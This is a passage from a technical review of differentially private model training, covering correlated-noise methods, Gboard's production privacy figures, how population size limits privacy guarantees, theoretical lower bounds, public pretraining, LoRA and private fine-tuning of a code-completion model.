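BLT almost matched BandMF while using 114 times less memory for noise, even though BandMF benefited from the number of rounds and the separation being known exactly. The comparison also favoured the tree, because it used the more accurate version of the tree and a privacy calculation that can only understate the tree's privacy loss.

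The differences in accuracy are small, at most 0.7 percentage points between BandMF and the tree, but they correspond to larger differences in privacy. The tree's error is about 1.45 times BandMF's. For a fixed noise pattern, ρ is inversely proportional to the square of the noise, so BandMF should reach the same error as the tree with a ρ about 2.1 times smaller.

A method with lower calculated error can still produce a less accurate model, as the last row of the table shows. BLT designed for one participation had lower calculated error than the tree but was slightly less accurate at ε = 2.

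### Results in Gboard

The gain in production was close to that estimate. Replacing only the tree noise with BandMF cut the ρ of one Gboard model from 0.52 to 0.24, a factor of 2.2. The starting value matches the ρ of the Spanish model that Xu and colleagues trained for 1,750 rounds with secure aggregation.

Xu and Zhang report another improvement for Spain, from ε = 5.37 to ε = 3.42, again from changing only the noise, with the same number of phones per round. These figures seem to describe a different pair of models. An ε of 5.37 fits the newer Spanish model with ρ = 0.35. An ε of 3.42 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.16 by the conversions in the BLT paper, so ρ again fell by a factor of about 2.2.

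McMahan and colleagues then tried BLT on four keyboard models, all pretrained on public data. For each language, the table compares runs with the same number of phones per round. Accuracy is for next-word prediction on phones held out from training.

| Language | Earlier noise | Separation planned for BLT | Separation reached with BLT | ρ, earlier | ρ, BLT | Accuracy, earlier | Accuracy, BLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
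| Spanish (Spain) | BandMF | 400 | 300 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 14.07% | 13.98% |
| Indonesian | Tree | 400 | 447 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 5.80% | 5.87% |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | BandMF | 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 13.77% | 13.86% |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | Tree | 100 | 92 | 1.33 | 1.11 | 13.58% | 13.76% |

BLT gave a smaller ρ in all four languages, with about the same or slightly better accuracy. For Spain, much of the difference is probably because some phones came back after only 296 rounds, while the BandMF matrix had 400 bands. In Brazil, nobody took part more than once, so BandMF had no penalty from overlap, and the two methods gave nearly equal results.

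The Indonesian improvement is much larger than a factor of 2.2, partly because that run ended just after completing a block of 2,048 rounds. All five of a phone's participations could fall within that block, which contributes 25 to a tree sum of about 92.

Portugal had the smallest privacy gain over tree noise. The BLT model there was more accurate, so some of the benefit went into quality instead of privacy. In a live test, its users changed 0.38% fewer of their words than users of the tree-noise model, but typed 0.24% fewer words per minute.

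These comparisons are less controlled than the StackOverflow test, because separation depends on when phones are available and differed slightly between runs. The noise multipliers in these runs were 7 for the tree, 1.4 to 4.5 for BandMF and 3.1 to 8.7 for BLT, but each method scales C differently, so equal multipliers do not mean equal noise in the model.

Google has since used the BLT settings for a separation of 400 by default, without searching for new ones for each language. It used them to launch an English model at ε = 4.84 and a Spanish model for Argentina at ε = 5.73. By May 2025, differentially private models had replaced all of Gboard's earlier language models trained with federated learning.

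### Regenerating noise instead of storing it

*DP-λCGD* (Kalinin, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no memory for past noise. It uses the scheme from the four-round example, but with an adjustable fraction λ in place of one half. Computers produce noise with a pseudorandom generator, whose output depends entirely on a small internal state. The method saves that state, uses it one round later to generate the same noise again, and subtracts part of that noise.

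This slowed training of the larger models tested by less than 2%. Keeping the noise in the computer's main memory and copying it to the graphics processor slowed some runs by up to 78%. BandMF and BLT cannot use the faster method efficiently, because their noise in each round depends on draws going back to the first round.

Because the method is simple, Kalinin and colleagues could also test whether minimizing the calculated error gives the best model. The λ that gave the best model was consistently smaller than the one that minimized the calculated error, and it differed between an image task and a text task. This is probably because training itself corrects some old noise. If noise pushes a parameter the wrong way, later gradients push it back, so cancelling that noise helps less than the calculation assumes.

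Looking back only one round limits how much noise the method can cancel. In *Beyond Square Roots*, Kalinin, Andersson and colleagues (2026) extend it to several rounds with an explicit formula that requires no search over matrices. A single number γ between 0 and 1 determines what fraction of each earlier round's noise the server subtracts. At γ = ½, the fractions for the three previous rounds, most recent first, are 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16. At γ = 0.8, they are 0.8, 0.08 and 0.032, which works better when the server can look back only a few rounds.

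For 2,048 rounds and eight participations, without random sampling, *Beyond Square Roots* gives an error of 12.5 for a plain tree, 9.7 for DP-λCGD, 6.7 for the new formula, 6.65 for BLT and 6.35 for BandMF. In this setting, DP-λCGD has a lower error than the tree even though it uses noise from only one earlier round. The new formula nearly matches BLT and can still regenerate its noise, although regenerating noise from more rounds takes more time.

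### When random sampling leaves little to gain

In a data centre, correlated noise reduces the privacy gain from random sampling, because one contribution leaves traces in many rounds and gives an outsider more chances to detect it.

The number of bands sets the balance between the two. With one band, BandMF is the same as DP-SGD. Choquette-Choo and colleagues give the example of 2,000 rounds on CIFAR-10, with batches of 500 from 50,000 images. DP-SGD has the privacy of 2,000 rounds that each sample 1% of the data, while BandMF with ten bands and cyclic Poisson sampling has the privacy of 200 rounds that each sample 10%. By the earlier rule that each round adds about q²/(2z²) to ρ when noise is large, ten bands make ρ ten times as high. To keep ρ the same, the noise would have to be about 3.2 times as large, which can outweigh the benefit of cancelling.

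Sampling protects less when there is little noise, so adding bands gives up less protection. The best number of bands therefore falls as the privacy budget tightens. In StackOverflow runs with central sampling, Choquette-Choo and colleagues used 64 bands at ε = 8 and only 9 at ε = 1. With the b-min-sep scheme of Dong and Ganesh, adding bands gives up less of the protection from sampling, but still gives up some.

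Kalinin and colleagues calculated each method's error for ten passes over CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. All columns after the first include the effect of random sampling.

| Noise | ε = 8, no sampling | ε = 8 | ε = 2 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 83.9 | 21.8 | 31.7 | 40.1 | 59.2 | 100.3 |
| DP-λCGD, λ = 0.9 | 19.7 | 13.3 | 24.7 | 33.7 | 54.3 | 97.7 |
| BLT | 8.1 | 5.9 | 19.5 | 36.0 | 69.4 | 127.7 |
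| BandMF, one pass wide | 7.8 | 5.8 | 19.2 | 35.9 | 68.0 | 128.8 |

Without sampling, DP-SGD has about ten times the error of BLT. With sampling, it has less than four times the error at ε = 8 and almost the same error at ε = 1. At ε = 0.5 and below, DP-SGD is better than BLT and wide-band BandMF. Weaker correlation avoids this loss. DP-λCGD and BandMF with 16 bands both stay slightly ahead of DP-SGD even at ε = 0.25.

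Large batches also reduce the benefit of correlating noise, because each person takes part again sooner. When everyone takes part in every round, Kalinin and colleagues prove that independent noise gives the lowest average error, with slightly less noise early in training and more later. This improves on DP-SGD by only about 6%, and the extra noise at the end may make it a poor choice for the final model. In their runs without sampling, more passes at a fixed batch size had the opposite effect, and the best λ rose.

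The accuracy gained from correlated noise also depends on how well DP-SGD is set up. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 9 with sampling, *Back to Square Roots* (2025) reports 44.6% for DP-SGD after ten passes and 61.8% for correlated noise. *Beyond Square Roots* used a different image model, trained for 20 passes with batches of 512, and tuned each method's learning rate separately. At ε = 8, DP-SGD then reached 64.5%, and the new formula, using up to 63 earlier rounds, reached 68.5%. At ε = 0.5, DP-SGD scored 49.3% and the formula 48.6%, but the difference was well within the variation between runs.

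The same researchers also fine-tuned BERT-Base, a pretrained language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. At ε = 8, DP-SGD scored 90.8% and the correlated methods scored between 90.4% and 91.7%, too close to rank the methods. The model had already learned most of what it needed for this task during pretraining, so lower noise could improve its score only slightly.

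## Why a small population makes the trade-off harder

Timers, random sampling and correlated noise make better use of a given population but do not enlarge it. When the population is small, a training run of the same length has to use each person's data more often, so reaching the same model quality uses more of the privacy budget. Google had this problem with its keyboard models. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues wrote that it was hard to maintain both quality and strong privacy, especially with a small training population.

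### How the budget depends on population

A run of T rounds with m participants per round needs Tm participations in total. If N users share them as evenly as possible, each takes part about

k = Tm/N

times, rounded up to a whole number for the most frequent participants. The minimum separation b can then be at most N/m. Any less even schedule gives a larger k or a smaller b.

With independent noise, ρ = k/(2z²). Model quality depends mostly on the noise per participant, r = z/m, so it helps to write z as rm. Leaving out the rounding, this gives

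ρ ≈ T / (2Nmr²).

If model quality, the number of rounds and the number of participants per round stay the same, ρ is inversely proportional to the number of users in the population. Halving the population doubles ρ and raises the corresponding ε by a factor of about 1.4.

Larger rounds lower ρ, even though each user returns sooner. Doubling m doubles k, but it also allows z to double without adding noise per participant. Because ρ falls with the square of z, it halves overall.

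The next table applies this to two populations the size of Gboard's for Brazil and Portugal. Each run has 2,000 rounds and independent noise, and ε is the textbook value at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

| Population | m | z | r | k | ρ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.6 million | 6,500 | 7 | 0.0011 | 1 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| 830,000 | 6,500 | 7 | 0.0011 | 16 | 0.163 | 4.0 |
| 830,000, more noise | 6,500 | 28 | 0.0043 | 16 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
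| 830,000, larger rounds | 104,000 | 112 | 0.0011 | 251 | 0.010 | 1.0 |

The run needs 13 million participations. The larger population can supply them without using anyone twice, while in the smaller one some people have to take part 16 times. (The populations differ by a factor of 20, but ρ differs only by 16 because the larger population has people to spare.)

With the smaller population, matching the stronger guarantee requires either four times as much noise per participant, which lowers quality, or 104,000 participants in every round, which keeps the quality the same. The second option uses an eighth of the population in each round, and each member would take part about 250 times.

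Tree noise raises these values of ρ, though it leaves less noise in the model. At z = 7, the larger population would have a ρ of 0.11 and the smaller one about 3.1. The ratio between them rises from 16 to 27 because nine of the 16 participations can fall within a single block of 1,024 rounds.

### If everyone could take part in every round

Now suppose that every user takes part in every round, so that m = N and k = T. Then ρ = T/(2N²r²), and the noise per participant needed for a given ρ is

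r = √(T/(2ρ)) / N.

Half the population therefore means twice the noise per participant.

Secret random sampling gives about the same result with much smaller rounds. By the earlier rule for large noise, each round adds q²/(2z²) to ρ, where q = m/N is the chance of selection. When z = rm, m cancels, and the total over T rounds is again T/(2N²r²).

By this formula, matching Gboard's noise level of r = 0.0011 over 2,000 rounds requires about 33,000 people at ρ = 0.81, or about 290,000 at ρ = 0.01. Portugal's 830,000 devices would be more than enough, but they count as a small population because Google cannot choose phones secretly at random or include most of them in every round.

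The rule for large noise overstates the benefit of a large population when there is little noise. In their 2017 work on user-level privacy, McMahan and colleagues calculated guarantees for random samples of about 1,000 users at z = 1, and found that a larger population mainly allowed longer training. For a single round, increasing the population from a million to a billion lowered ε only from 1.17 to 0.84. After a million rounds, ε was 8.13 with a million users and 0.88 with a billion.

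### Gboard's populations in 2023

Xu and colleagues used a noise multiplier of 7 and 6,500 devices per round for every language in the first large set of private Gboard models, which makes the models useful to compare. The table lists their next-word models in order of estimated population, except for the two that used secure aggregation. The column "Fewest possible k" is Tm/N rounded up.

| Model | Devices (millions) | Rounds | Fewest possible k | Actual k | ρ |
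|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 | 530 | 5 | 8 | 1.86 |
| British English | 2.38 | 980 | 3 | 4 | 0.48 |
| French | 2.79 | 1,280 | 3 | 5 | 0.89 |
| German | 3.24 | 930 | 2 | 4 | 0.48 |
| Italian | 3.32 | 1,620 | 4 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Spanish (Argentina) | 4.09 | 640 | 2 | 5 | 0.84 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.21 | 1,900 | 3 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Indian English | 7.72 | 1,290 | 2 | 6 | 1.14 |
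| Spanish (Mexico) | 9.96 | 1,980 | 2 | 5 | 0.64 |
| US English | 13 | 2,800 | 2 | 7 | 1.31 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 | 3,600 | 2 | 3 | 0.45 |

The two Portuguese-language models fit the theory well. Brazil's training run was almost seven times as long as Portugal's, yet its ρ was about a quarter as large.

Xu and colleagues describe a general link between larger populations and stronger guarantees, but the link is weak in this table, with a rank correlation of only about −0.2. US English had the second-largest ρ even though it had 13 million devices, and Indian English had a weaker guarantee than several populations less than half its size. Spain had the smallest ρ with only 4.21 million devices.

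Most of these exceptions come from differences in how evenly participation was spread across phones. In Spain, phones took part as few times as the population and run length allowed. Some US phones could have taken part seven times, when an even spread would have required only two.

With perfect spacing, the tree formula gives an estimated ρ of 0.27 instead of 1.31 for US English, and 0.82 instead of 1.86 for Portugal. Portugal's ρ would then have been three times the US figure, despite less than a fifth as many rounds. Poor spacing therefore hides much of the effect of population in the published figures.

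A small population also limits how long engineers can train. Xu and colleagues point out that with about a million devices and 6,500 per round, the separation has to stay below about 153 rounds, which makes a strong guarantee difficult over 3,000 rounds. Even so, users of Portugal's model picked suggested words 3.99% more often than with the older model, which relied on counts of short word sequences.

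### Reaching ε below 1

In February 2024, Xu and Zhang announced a Portuguese model for Brazil with ε = 0.994 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. To their knowledge, it was the first announced production model trained directly on user data with ε below 1. Training used correlated noise from a matrix factorization and ran for 2,000 rounds over 14 days. Each round included more than 12,000 devices, and each device could participate at most twice.

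These settings require at least 24 million participations, so limiting each device to two is possible only with at least 12 million devices. Brazil had about 16.6 million.

Spain's model reached only ε = 3.42 with the better noise and no increase in devices per round. The formula for independent noise implies that Spain would need about 47,000 devices per round to match Brazil's guarantee at the same quality, and that Portugal would need about 240,000 per round, or 29% of its devices.

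In their work on buffered noise (BLT), McMahan and colleagues tested larger rounds in both countries, raising the noise multiplier roughly in step.

| Model | m | z | Rounds | b | k | ρ | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 6,500 | 8.68 | 2,000 | 2,001 | 1 | 0.022 | 1.25 | 13.86% |
| Brazil | 12,000 | 16.1 | 2,000 | 1,181 | 2 | 0.014 | 0.98 | 13.96% |
| Portugal | 3,000 | 3.12 | 430 | 92 | 4 | 1.11 | 10.19 | 13.76% |
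| Portugal | 6,000 | 5.5 | 320 | 49 | 6 | 0.75 | 8.19 | 13.66% |

In both countries, the privacy guarantee became stronger and accuracy barely changed. In Portugal, ρ fell by about a third, although the formula for independent noise predicts a fall of about half for these settings. Larger rounds help less with correlated noise than with independent noise, because each person takes part again sooner.

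Even after the change, Portugal's ρ was more than 50 times Brazil's, and its training run was less than a sixth as long. Google launched the Portuguese re-ranking model at ε = 8.19 and the Brazilian one at ε = 1.23.

Other launches from the same period show that a small population is not the only cause of a weak guarantee. The re-ranking model for Mexico has ε = 11.58, a weaker guarantee than Portugal's, although Xu and colleagues had estimated Mexico's population at nearly 10 million devices. An Indonesian model with a population of about 8.9 million devices has ε = 2.74.

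### Using more of the available phones

The N in these formulas counts only devices that can contribute, which may be far fewer than the app's users. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, measured the difference for a Japanese Gboard model. During 38 days of ordinary federated training, 35.5 million devices were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task from the server, and 6.5 million received at least one but could not finish it. Phones that were available often, or when few others were, were more likely to take part.

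Google's newer system separates collecting the data from training on it. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once. The server can decrypt the data only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents from the operator and can prove which program it is running. Phones check in advance that the permitted programs appear in a public log.

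For the Japanese model, this system collected data from 17.8 million devices in about six days and used all of it. Training no longer depended on which phones were charging, so the server could spread participations evenly. Phones also had much less work to do, and few failed to finish.

An English model shows what even spacing does for privacy. The table compares the two systems at 5,000 rounds, with 6,500 devices per round.

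| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum separation b | 561 | 1,822 |
| Maximum participations k | 8 | 3 |
| Noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The new values of b and k are about the best possible for the 11.8 million uploads. The same privacy guarantee needs 46% less noise per participant. Daly and colleagues think the true gain in quality is larger, because the noise pattern also works better with the longer separation.

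A live test then compared an English model from the new system with the production model, using 3.5 million devices in each group. The new model's ρ was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the production model after adjusting for the type of noise. Typing speed and the share of words that users changed stayed about the same. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

With the data already on the server, engineers can also choose T and m more freely. Daly and colleagues calculated that, for 10 million devices at ρ = 0.5 and a fixed total number of participations, fewer and larger rounds gave a better signal-to-noise ratio. But larger rounds bring diminishing returns in how much the model learns per round, which limits the benefit.

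The ratio also drops suddenly when a run becomes long enough to force one more participation per device. With 6,500 devices per round, 10 million devices can fill 1,538 rounds without any device repeating. One more round forces a second participation, which would require about 41% more noise for the same guarantee if the noise is independent. The best time to stop is therefore just before such an increase. In a small population, the increases come more often but are smaller, and going from 15 participations to 16 requires only about 3% more noise.

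This approach could help small populations considerably, because the server could run a round with 104,000 phones without needing them all online at once. But Google has used the system only for models of up to 10 million parameters, and the protected hardware has known security weaknesses. The operator can also see which encrypted uploads each round uses, so training loses the privacy gain from secret random sampling. Daly and colleagues suggest shuffling the uploads or fetching more than each round needs, so that the operator cannot tell which ones the program used.

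### Pooling populations

Several small populations can share one model. Xu and Zhang trained a Spanish model on devices from several Latin American countries, with settings similar to Brazil's, and again reached ε = 0.994. Mexico's estimated 10 million devices alone would have been too few for a limit of two participations. Google launched the shared model in Colombia, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico and Venezuela, and Xu and Zhang report that it significantly improved quality in many countries.

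Pooling users across countries can make a model worse at words used in only one country. If four countries of equal size pool their users and keep ρ, T and m the same, the population quadruples and, by the formula above, the noise per participant halves. A word that is equally common in all four countries becomes twice as easy to learn, since its share of users stays the same. A word used in only one country becomes twice as hard to learn, because its share of users falls to a quarter while the noise only halves.

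Larger rounds can avoid this loss. If the pooled run also uses four times as many participants per round, the noise per participant falls to a quarter, so the local word is as easy to learn as before and the shared word is four times as easy. Pooling therefore works best when the larger population also leads to larger rounds.

Even without noise, a pooled model may fit each country less well. For example, many Mexicans call a city bus a "camión", while Argentinians call it a "colectivo". A pooled model that is not given the user's country has to split its prediction between the two words, and the larger country will have more influence on the split.

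*FedLLM-Bench* (2024), a set of tests for training large language models across many users, gives some evidence on this from a setting other than keyboards. It compared training alone with training together for users of eight languages. Training together gave better results on average, but not for every language. Grouping users by language beat training alone in every language and had the highest average score. Groups of related languages, such as French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, did about as well as the full pool or better, with fewer users.

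Those comparisons did not add privacy noise, which would favour larger pools. The best pool size therefore depends on the privacy budget as well as on how similar the groups are. Google pooled less widely for its later re-ranking models than it did in 2024, training separate versions for Argentina (ε = 5.73), Mexico (ε = 11.58) and the other Latin American countries together (ε = 6.84). All three have much weaker privacy guarantees than the pooled next-word model.

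### Limits that no algorithm can avoid

Better algorithms cannot remove the dependence on population altogether. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved this for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and so have no separate valleys where training can get stuck. For a model with d parameters, suitably scaled, even the best (ε, δ)-DP method has an average excess loss per person of about

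√d / (Nε)

on the hardest datasets, apart from logarithmic factors. Bassily and colleagues also gave an algorithm that reaches this limit. (They state the total loss over all N people, √d/ε, which does not depend on N.) If the loss curves upward strongly enough everywhere, the limit improves to about d/(N²ε²).

In the general convex case, shrinking the population to a twentieth of its size multiplies the unavoidable excess loss by 20. This matches the earlier result for full participation, where the noise per participant is proportional to 1/N. When a fixed number of phones participate in each round, a larger population helps less, because the noise falls only as 1/√N at a fixed privacy budget.

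These limits do not predict the quality of a keyboard model, because the training loss of a neural network is not convex and real text is unlikely to be the hardest possible data.

Adding users reduces the error due to privacy more than collecting more text from each user does. In *Learning with User-Level Privacy*, Levy, Sun and colleagues (2021) found that, under guarantees covering everything a person contributes, this error falls as 1/N with the number of users, N, but only as 1/√w with the number of texts per user, w. With a twentieth as many users, each would have to supply 400 times as much text to keep the error the same.

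Extra text from the same people can reduce the privacy error if people write in similar ways, but not if their writing can differ without limit. Levy and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data from more users rather than more data from each.

Their bounds also suggest when a population counts as small. Sampling error, which exists even without privacy, shrinks as 1/√N, while the error from privacy shrinks as √d/(Nε). The two are equal when N is about d/ε², and below that, privacy adds more error than sampling does. For a model with d = 2.4 million parameters, the crossover would be at about 2.4 million people for ε = 1 and 30,000 for ε = 9. These figures are rough because the bounds leave out constants.

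With a fixed number of people, the error never reaches zero, however much text each person supplies. Levy and colleagues proved that it stays above a level proportional to e^(−εN). *Tight and Robust Private Mean Estimation with Few Users* (2021) gives a related minimum for estimating an average. If there are no more than

(1/(3ε)) · ln(1/δ)

users, no private method can reliably locate the average to within any fixed distance. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, at least eight people are needed. This minimum is tiny compared with any keyboard population, so the number of parameters matters far more in practice.

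The requirement is stricter under local DP, where each person adds noise before sending anything. *Rate Optimality and Phase Transition for User-Level Local Differential Privacy* (Kent, 2024) shows that under local DP too, the error cannot in general shrink to zero for a fixed number of users, even with unlimited data from each.

### A language problem where privacy can be free

Privacy does not always make a small dataset less useful. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies two simplified problems in which a language is a set of valid strings. The learner has a list of candidate languages and sees n random strings. It must either choose the language that best fits the source of those strings (identification) or produce a valid string that was not among them (generation).

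For identification at any fixed ε, the error falls at the same rate with privacy as without it. The learner compares how often each candidate fails to contain a string. Random variation in the sample can easily reverse a close comparison, but reversing it deliberately would require changing many examples. Enough data to overcome the random variation is therefore also enough to hide any one example.

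Privacy can hurt generation more. Without privacy, generation error falls exponentially with the number of examples, n. Pure DP, which sets δ to zero, can multiply the exponent by about min(1, ε). At ε = 0.1, 1,000 examples would then reduce error about as much as 100 would without privacy. This result assumes a public limit on how far the learner must search for strings that tell the candidates apart. Without such a limit, pure DP can rule out an exponential rate.

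Allowing a small δ largely avoids this problem. Li and colleagues show that (ε, δ)-DP can keep the exponential rate as long as ln(1/δ) grows more slowly than n. Private language model training normally uses Gaussian noise, which gives an (ε, δ) guarantee.

The result is consistent with the convex bounds because they address different problems. Li and colleagues study how fast the error falls for a fixed data source as the amount of data grows. Bassily and colleagues consider the hardest data for a model with many parameters, which is closer to training a keyboard model on data from a small population.

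### Small languages and hospitals

For a language with 50,000 keyboard users, training for 2,000 rounds with 6,500 phones per round would need each phone about 260 times. With z = 7 and independent noise, ρ would be about 2.7 and ε about 18. If a server could instead sample secretly from stored data, the same noise per participant would give a ρ of about 0.34 and an ε of about 6. An ε of 1 would still require about six times as much noise per participant.

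Pooling data with a related language could reduce the noise, but would probably work less well if the two languages share few words or use different scripts. Small languages also tend to have less public text for pretraining.

A hospital's records are already in one place, so it can use random sampling or very large batches, but it has few patients. With 20,000 patients and 2,000 rounds, the noise per participant would be about 0.0018 at ρ = 0.81, less than twice Gboard's level. At ρ = 0.01 it would be about 0.016, or 15 times Gboard's level. If ten such hospitals trained together at ρ = 0.01, the noise would fall to about 0.0016.

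This calculation works only if the privacy unit is a patient. If the guarantee had to hide any one hospital's whole contribution, N would be 10, and even at ρ = 0.81 the noise per participant would be more than 3,000 times Gboard's level. Hospitals that train together also need to account for patients they share. A patient with records at two hospitals could contribute twice to the same round, which would make that patient's ρ up to four times as large.

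## Starting from public data to need fewer private rounds

A model can learn most of a language, including its spelling, grammar and common phrases, from public text. Training on this text first (public pretraining) uses none of the privacy budget, because the privacy guarantee covers only the private data. The model can then use the private rounds to learn what is particular to that data, such as the abbreviations people use in messages.

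In the earlier rough model of the best run length, pretraining lowers A, the loss left for training to remove. Cutting A to a quarter of its value would shorten the best run in that example by about 280 rounds.

### Rounds saved in Gboard

Xu and colleagues pretrained each Gboard model on C4, a large collection of text from public web pages. For British English, the pretrained model needed about 1,000 fewer private rounds to reach a given accuracy with the same noise multiplier.

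The finished model trained for 980 rounds with a separation of 226 rounds and at most four participations per device, which gave a ρ of 0.48. Over 1,980 rounds with the same separation, a device could have taken part nine times. The tree formula then gives a ρ of about 1.3, which raises the textbook ε from 7.1 to about 12. Keeping ρ at 0.48 would have required a noise multiplier of about 11.5 instead of 7.

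Saving 1,000 rounds helps most when the population is small. At 6,500 devices per round, 1,000 rounds involve 6.5 million participations, an average of about eight per device in Portugal but only 0.4 per device in Brazil.

Further pretraining eventually stopped improving the final model, so Xu and colleagues used only half of C4. They also found that accuracy could fall in the first few private rounds.

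Models that shared their input and output embeddings were hard to fine-tune after pretraining. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and Gboard's have 96 numbers each. A model needs embeddings both to read words and to score candidates for the next word, and engineers can save space on phones by using one table of embeddings for both. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, sharing would cut a Gboard model from 2.4 million parameters to about 1.4 million.

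Xu and colleagues kept the tables separate. The extra parameters make the noise vector in each round about 30% longer, which offsets some of the benefit of pretraining.

### Pretraining text that resembles typing

Most web pages do not read like phone messages. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, expected that public text closer to real typing would save more of the privacy budget. They used PaLM 2-S, a large language model, to prepare such text in three ways, without access to any user data:

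- It picked out the C4 pages on topics that people would probably discuss on their phones, about 17% of the collection.
- It wrote chats for imaginary people of different ages, using different apps, at different times of day.
- It rewrote a fifth of the selected pages as chats.

The table shows how well models predicted the next word on users' phones after pretraining, before any private training.

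| Pretraining text | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 11.82% | 4.41% |
| Selected C4 pages | 14.25% | 4.91% |
| Chats | 13.08% | 4.01% |
| Selected pages and chats | 14.52% | 5.25% |

The chats alone did worse than the selected pages, possibly because the chats were less varied. The chats that the model wrote from scratch contained only 79% of the words in the keyboard model's vocabulary, and a model cannot learn an embedding for a word that is missing from its training data.

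After pretraining on the combined text, the US model reached 17% accuracy in about 600 private rounds, compared with 1,100 after pretraining on C4. The Indian model's accuracy during private training was about the same from either starting point.

Live tests compared the finished models at equal privacy, with ρ = 0.5 in the United States and 0.42 in India after 1,200 rounds. US users changed 0.64% fewer of their words with the new pretraining text and typed 0.11% more words per minute. In India the gains were 0.05% and 0.04%. These measures differ from prediction accuracy, but they suggest that a long private run makes up for much of the disadvantage of weaker pretraining. Better pretraining text may therefore be most useful when the private run must be short.

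### Why large pretrained models tolerate noise

*When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) points to pretrained models that performed well after private fine-tuning at ε between 2 and 6, with larger models tending to do better. This is surprising because longer noise vectors and the √d limit for convex losses both give reason to expect that models with billions of parameters would suffer more from private training than Gboard's small ones.

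One explanation is that only a few directions in parameter space affect the loss during fine-tuning. The earlier formula for a noisy training step assumed that the loss curves equally in all d directions. If it curves in only p of them, p replaces d in the formula, because noise in the other directions moves the parameters without changing the loss. A model with a billion parameters could then tolerate noise as well as a much smaller one.

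Li and colleagues prove a version of this for convex losses. Let Gₖ be the greatest length of the gradient that remains after removing its k most important directions, so that G₀ is the greatest full length. If Gₖ is at most G₀k^(−c) for some c above ½, the average excess loss is at most about

G₀D · (√ln(1/δ) / (εN))^(2c/(1+2c)),

where D is the distance from the starting point to the best parameters. The number of parameters does not appear. With c = 1, the loss falls as N^(−2/3), and for larger c it falls almost as fast as 1/N. Pretraining may also help by reducing D, since it can start the model closer to a good solution.

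This result is consistent with the √d limit, which applies when the parameters must stay within a fixed region. Li and colleagues drop that restriction and instead gently pull the parameters back towards their starting point.

Neural networks are not convex, so the proof does not cover them directly. But Li and colleagues also measured gradients during language model fine-tuning and found that most of the gradients' length lay in a few directions. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this pattern to reduce noise. It finds the main directions for a task, projects the gradients onto them and adds noise only in those directions.

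However, some parameters of large models tolerate noise less well than others. *DP-SelFT* (2026) attributes much of the quality lost in private fine-tuning to parts of the pretrained model that small changes can damage.

### Training fewer weights

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. A 2,048 × 2,048 weight matrix has about 4.2 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter for it is the product of a 2,048 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 2,048 matrix, so training updates and adds noise to only 32,768 numbers.

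In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained about one million LoRA parameters for a one-billion-parameter model. At the same clip norm and noise per participant, the noise vector is about 32 times shorter than in full fine-tuning. *LoRA and Privacy* (2026) finds that the low-rank projection can also strengthen the privacy guarantee at a fixed noise level.

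The measured benefits are less consistent. *DP-SelFT* cites earlier work in which LoRA gave a better trade-off than full private fine-tuning but still lost several points on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) tested an adapter with about 65,600 trainable parameters, fewer than LoRA, on emails and news text. The adapter predicted text better than LoRA at every privacy budget. Both lagged behind full fine-tuning, LoRA by more, so the number of trainable parameters is not the only thing that matters.

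*LoRA-Leak* (2025) found that adding DP to LoRA fine-tuning of Llama-2 noticeably reduced quality, even at ε = 10, and made training take 7 to 31 times as long. The paper concludes that the method is impractical.

### Private fine-tuning for code completion

Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) had better results at the software company JetBrains, reported in *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*. They fine-tuned Mellum, a four-billion-parameter model that fills in missing code, on private data from JetBrains' internal projects in the programming language Kotlin. Mellum had already been trained on over four trillion tokens of public code.

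Both the private and non-private versions used rank-8 LoRA adapters. The non-private version trained on 8 million examples and the private one on 80,000, because its training stopped at the privacy budget of about ε = 30. With batches of 512, the private version made about 156 updates in its single pass. Its noise multiplier was 0.2746, so the noise per participant was about 0.0005, half the Gboard level.

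| Model | Text overlap (ChrF++) | Quality rated by a language model | Longest run of matching lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 69.3 | 0.676 | 0.532 |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 75.3 | 0.753 | 0.643 |
| Fine-tuned with DP | 74.8 | 0.730 | 0.613 |

The private model kept 92% of the gain in text overlap, 70% in rated quality and 73% in matching lines. Grigorenko and colleagues call the differences between the two fine-tuned models statistically insignificant. The published error ranges support this for text overlap, but the other two differences are several times larger than their ranges.

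The researchers also tested whether an attacker could tell which pieces of code were in the training data. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training example above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. The attack scored 0.901 on the non-private model and 0.606 on the private one.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of DP, because the private model was also trained on a hundred times less data. A non-private model trained on the same 80,000 examples would show how much the noise reduced quality and how much of the drop in leakage came from DP.

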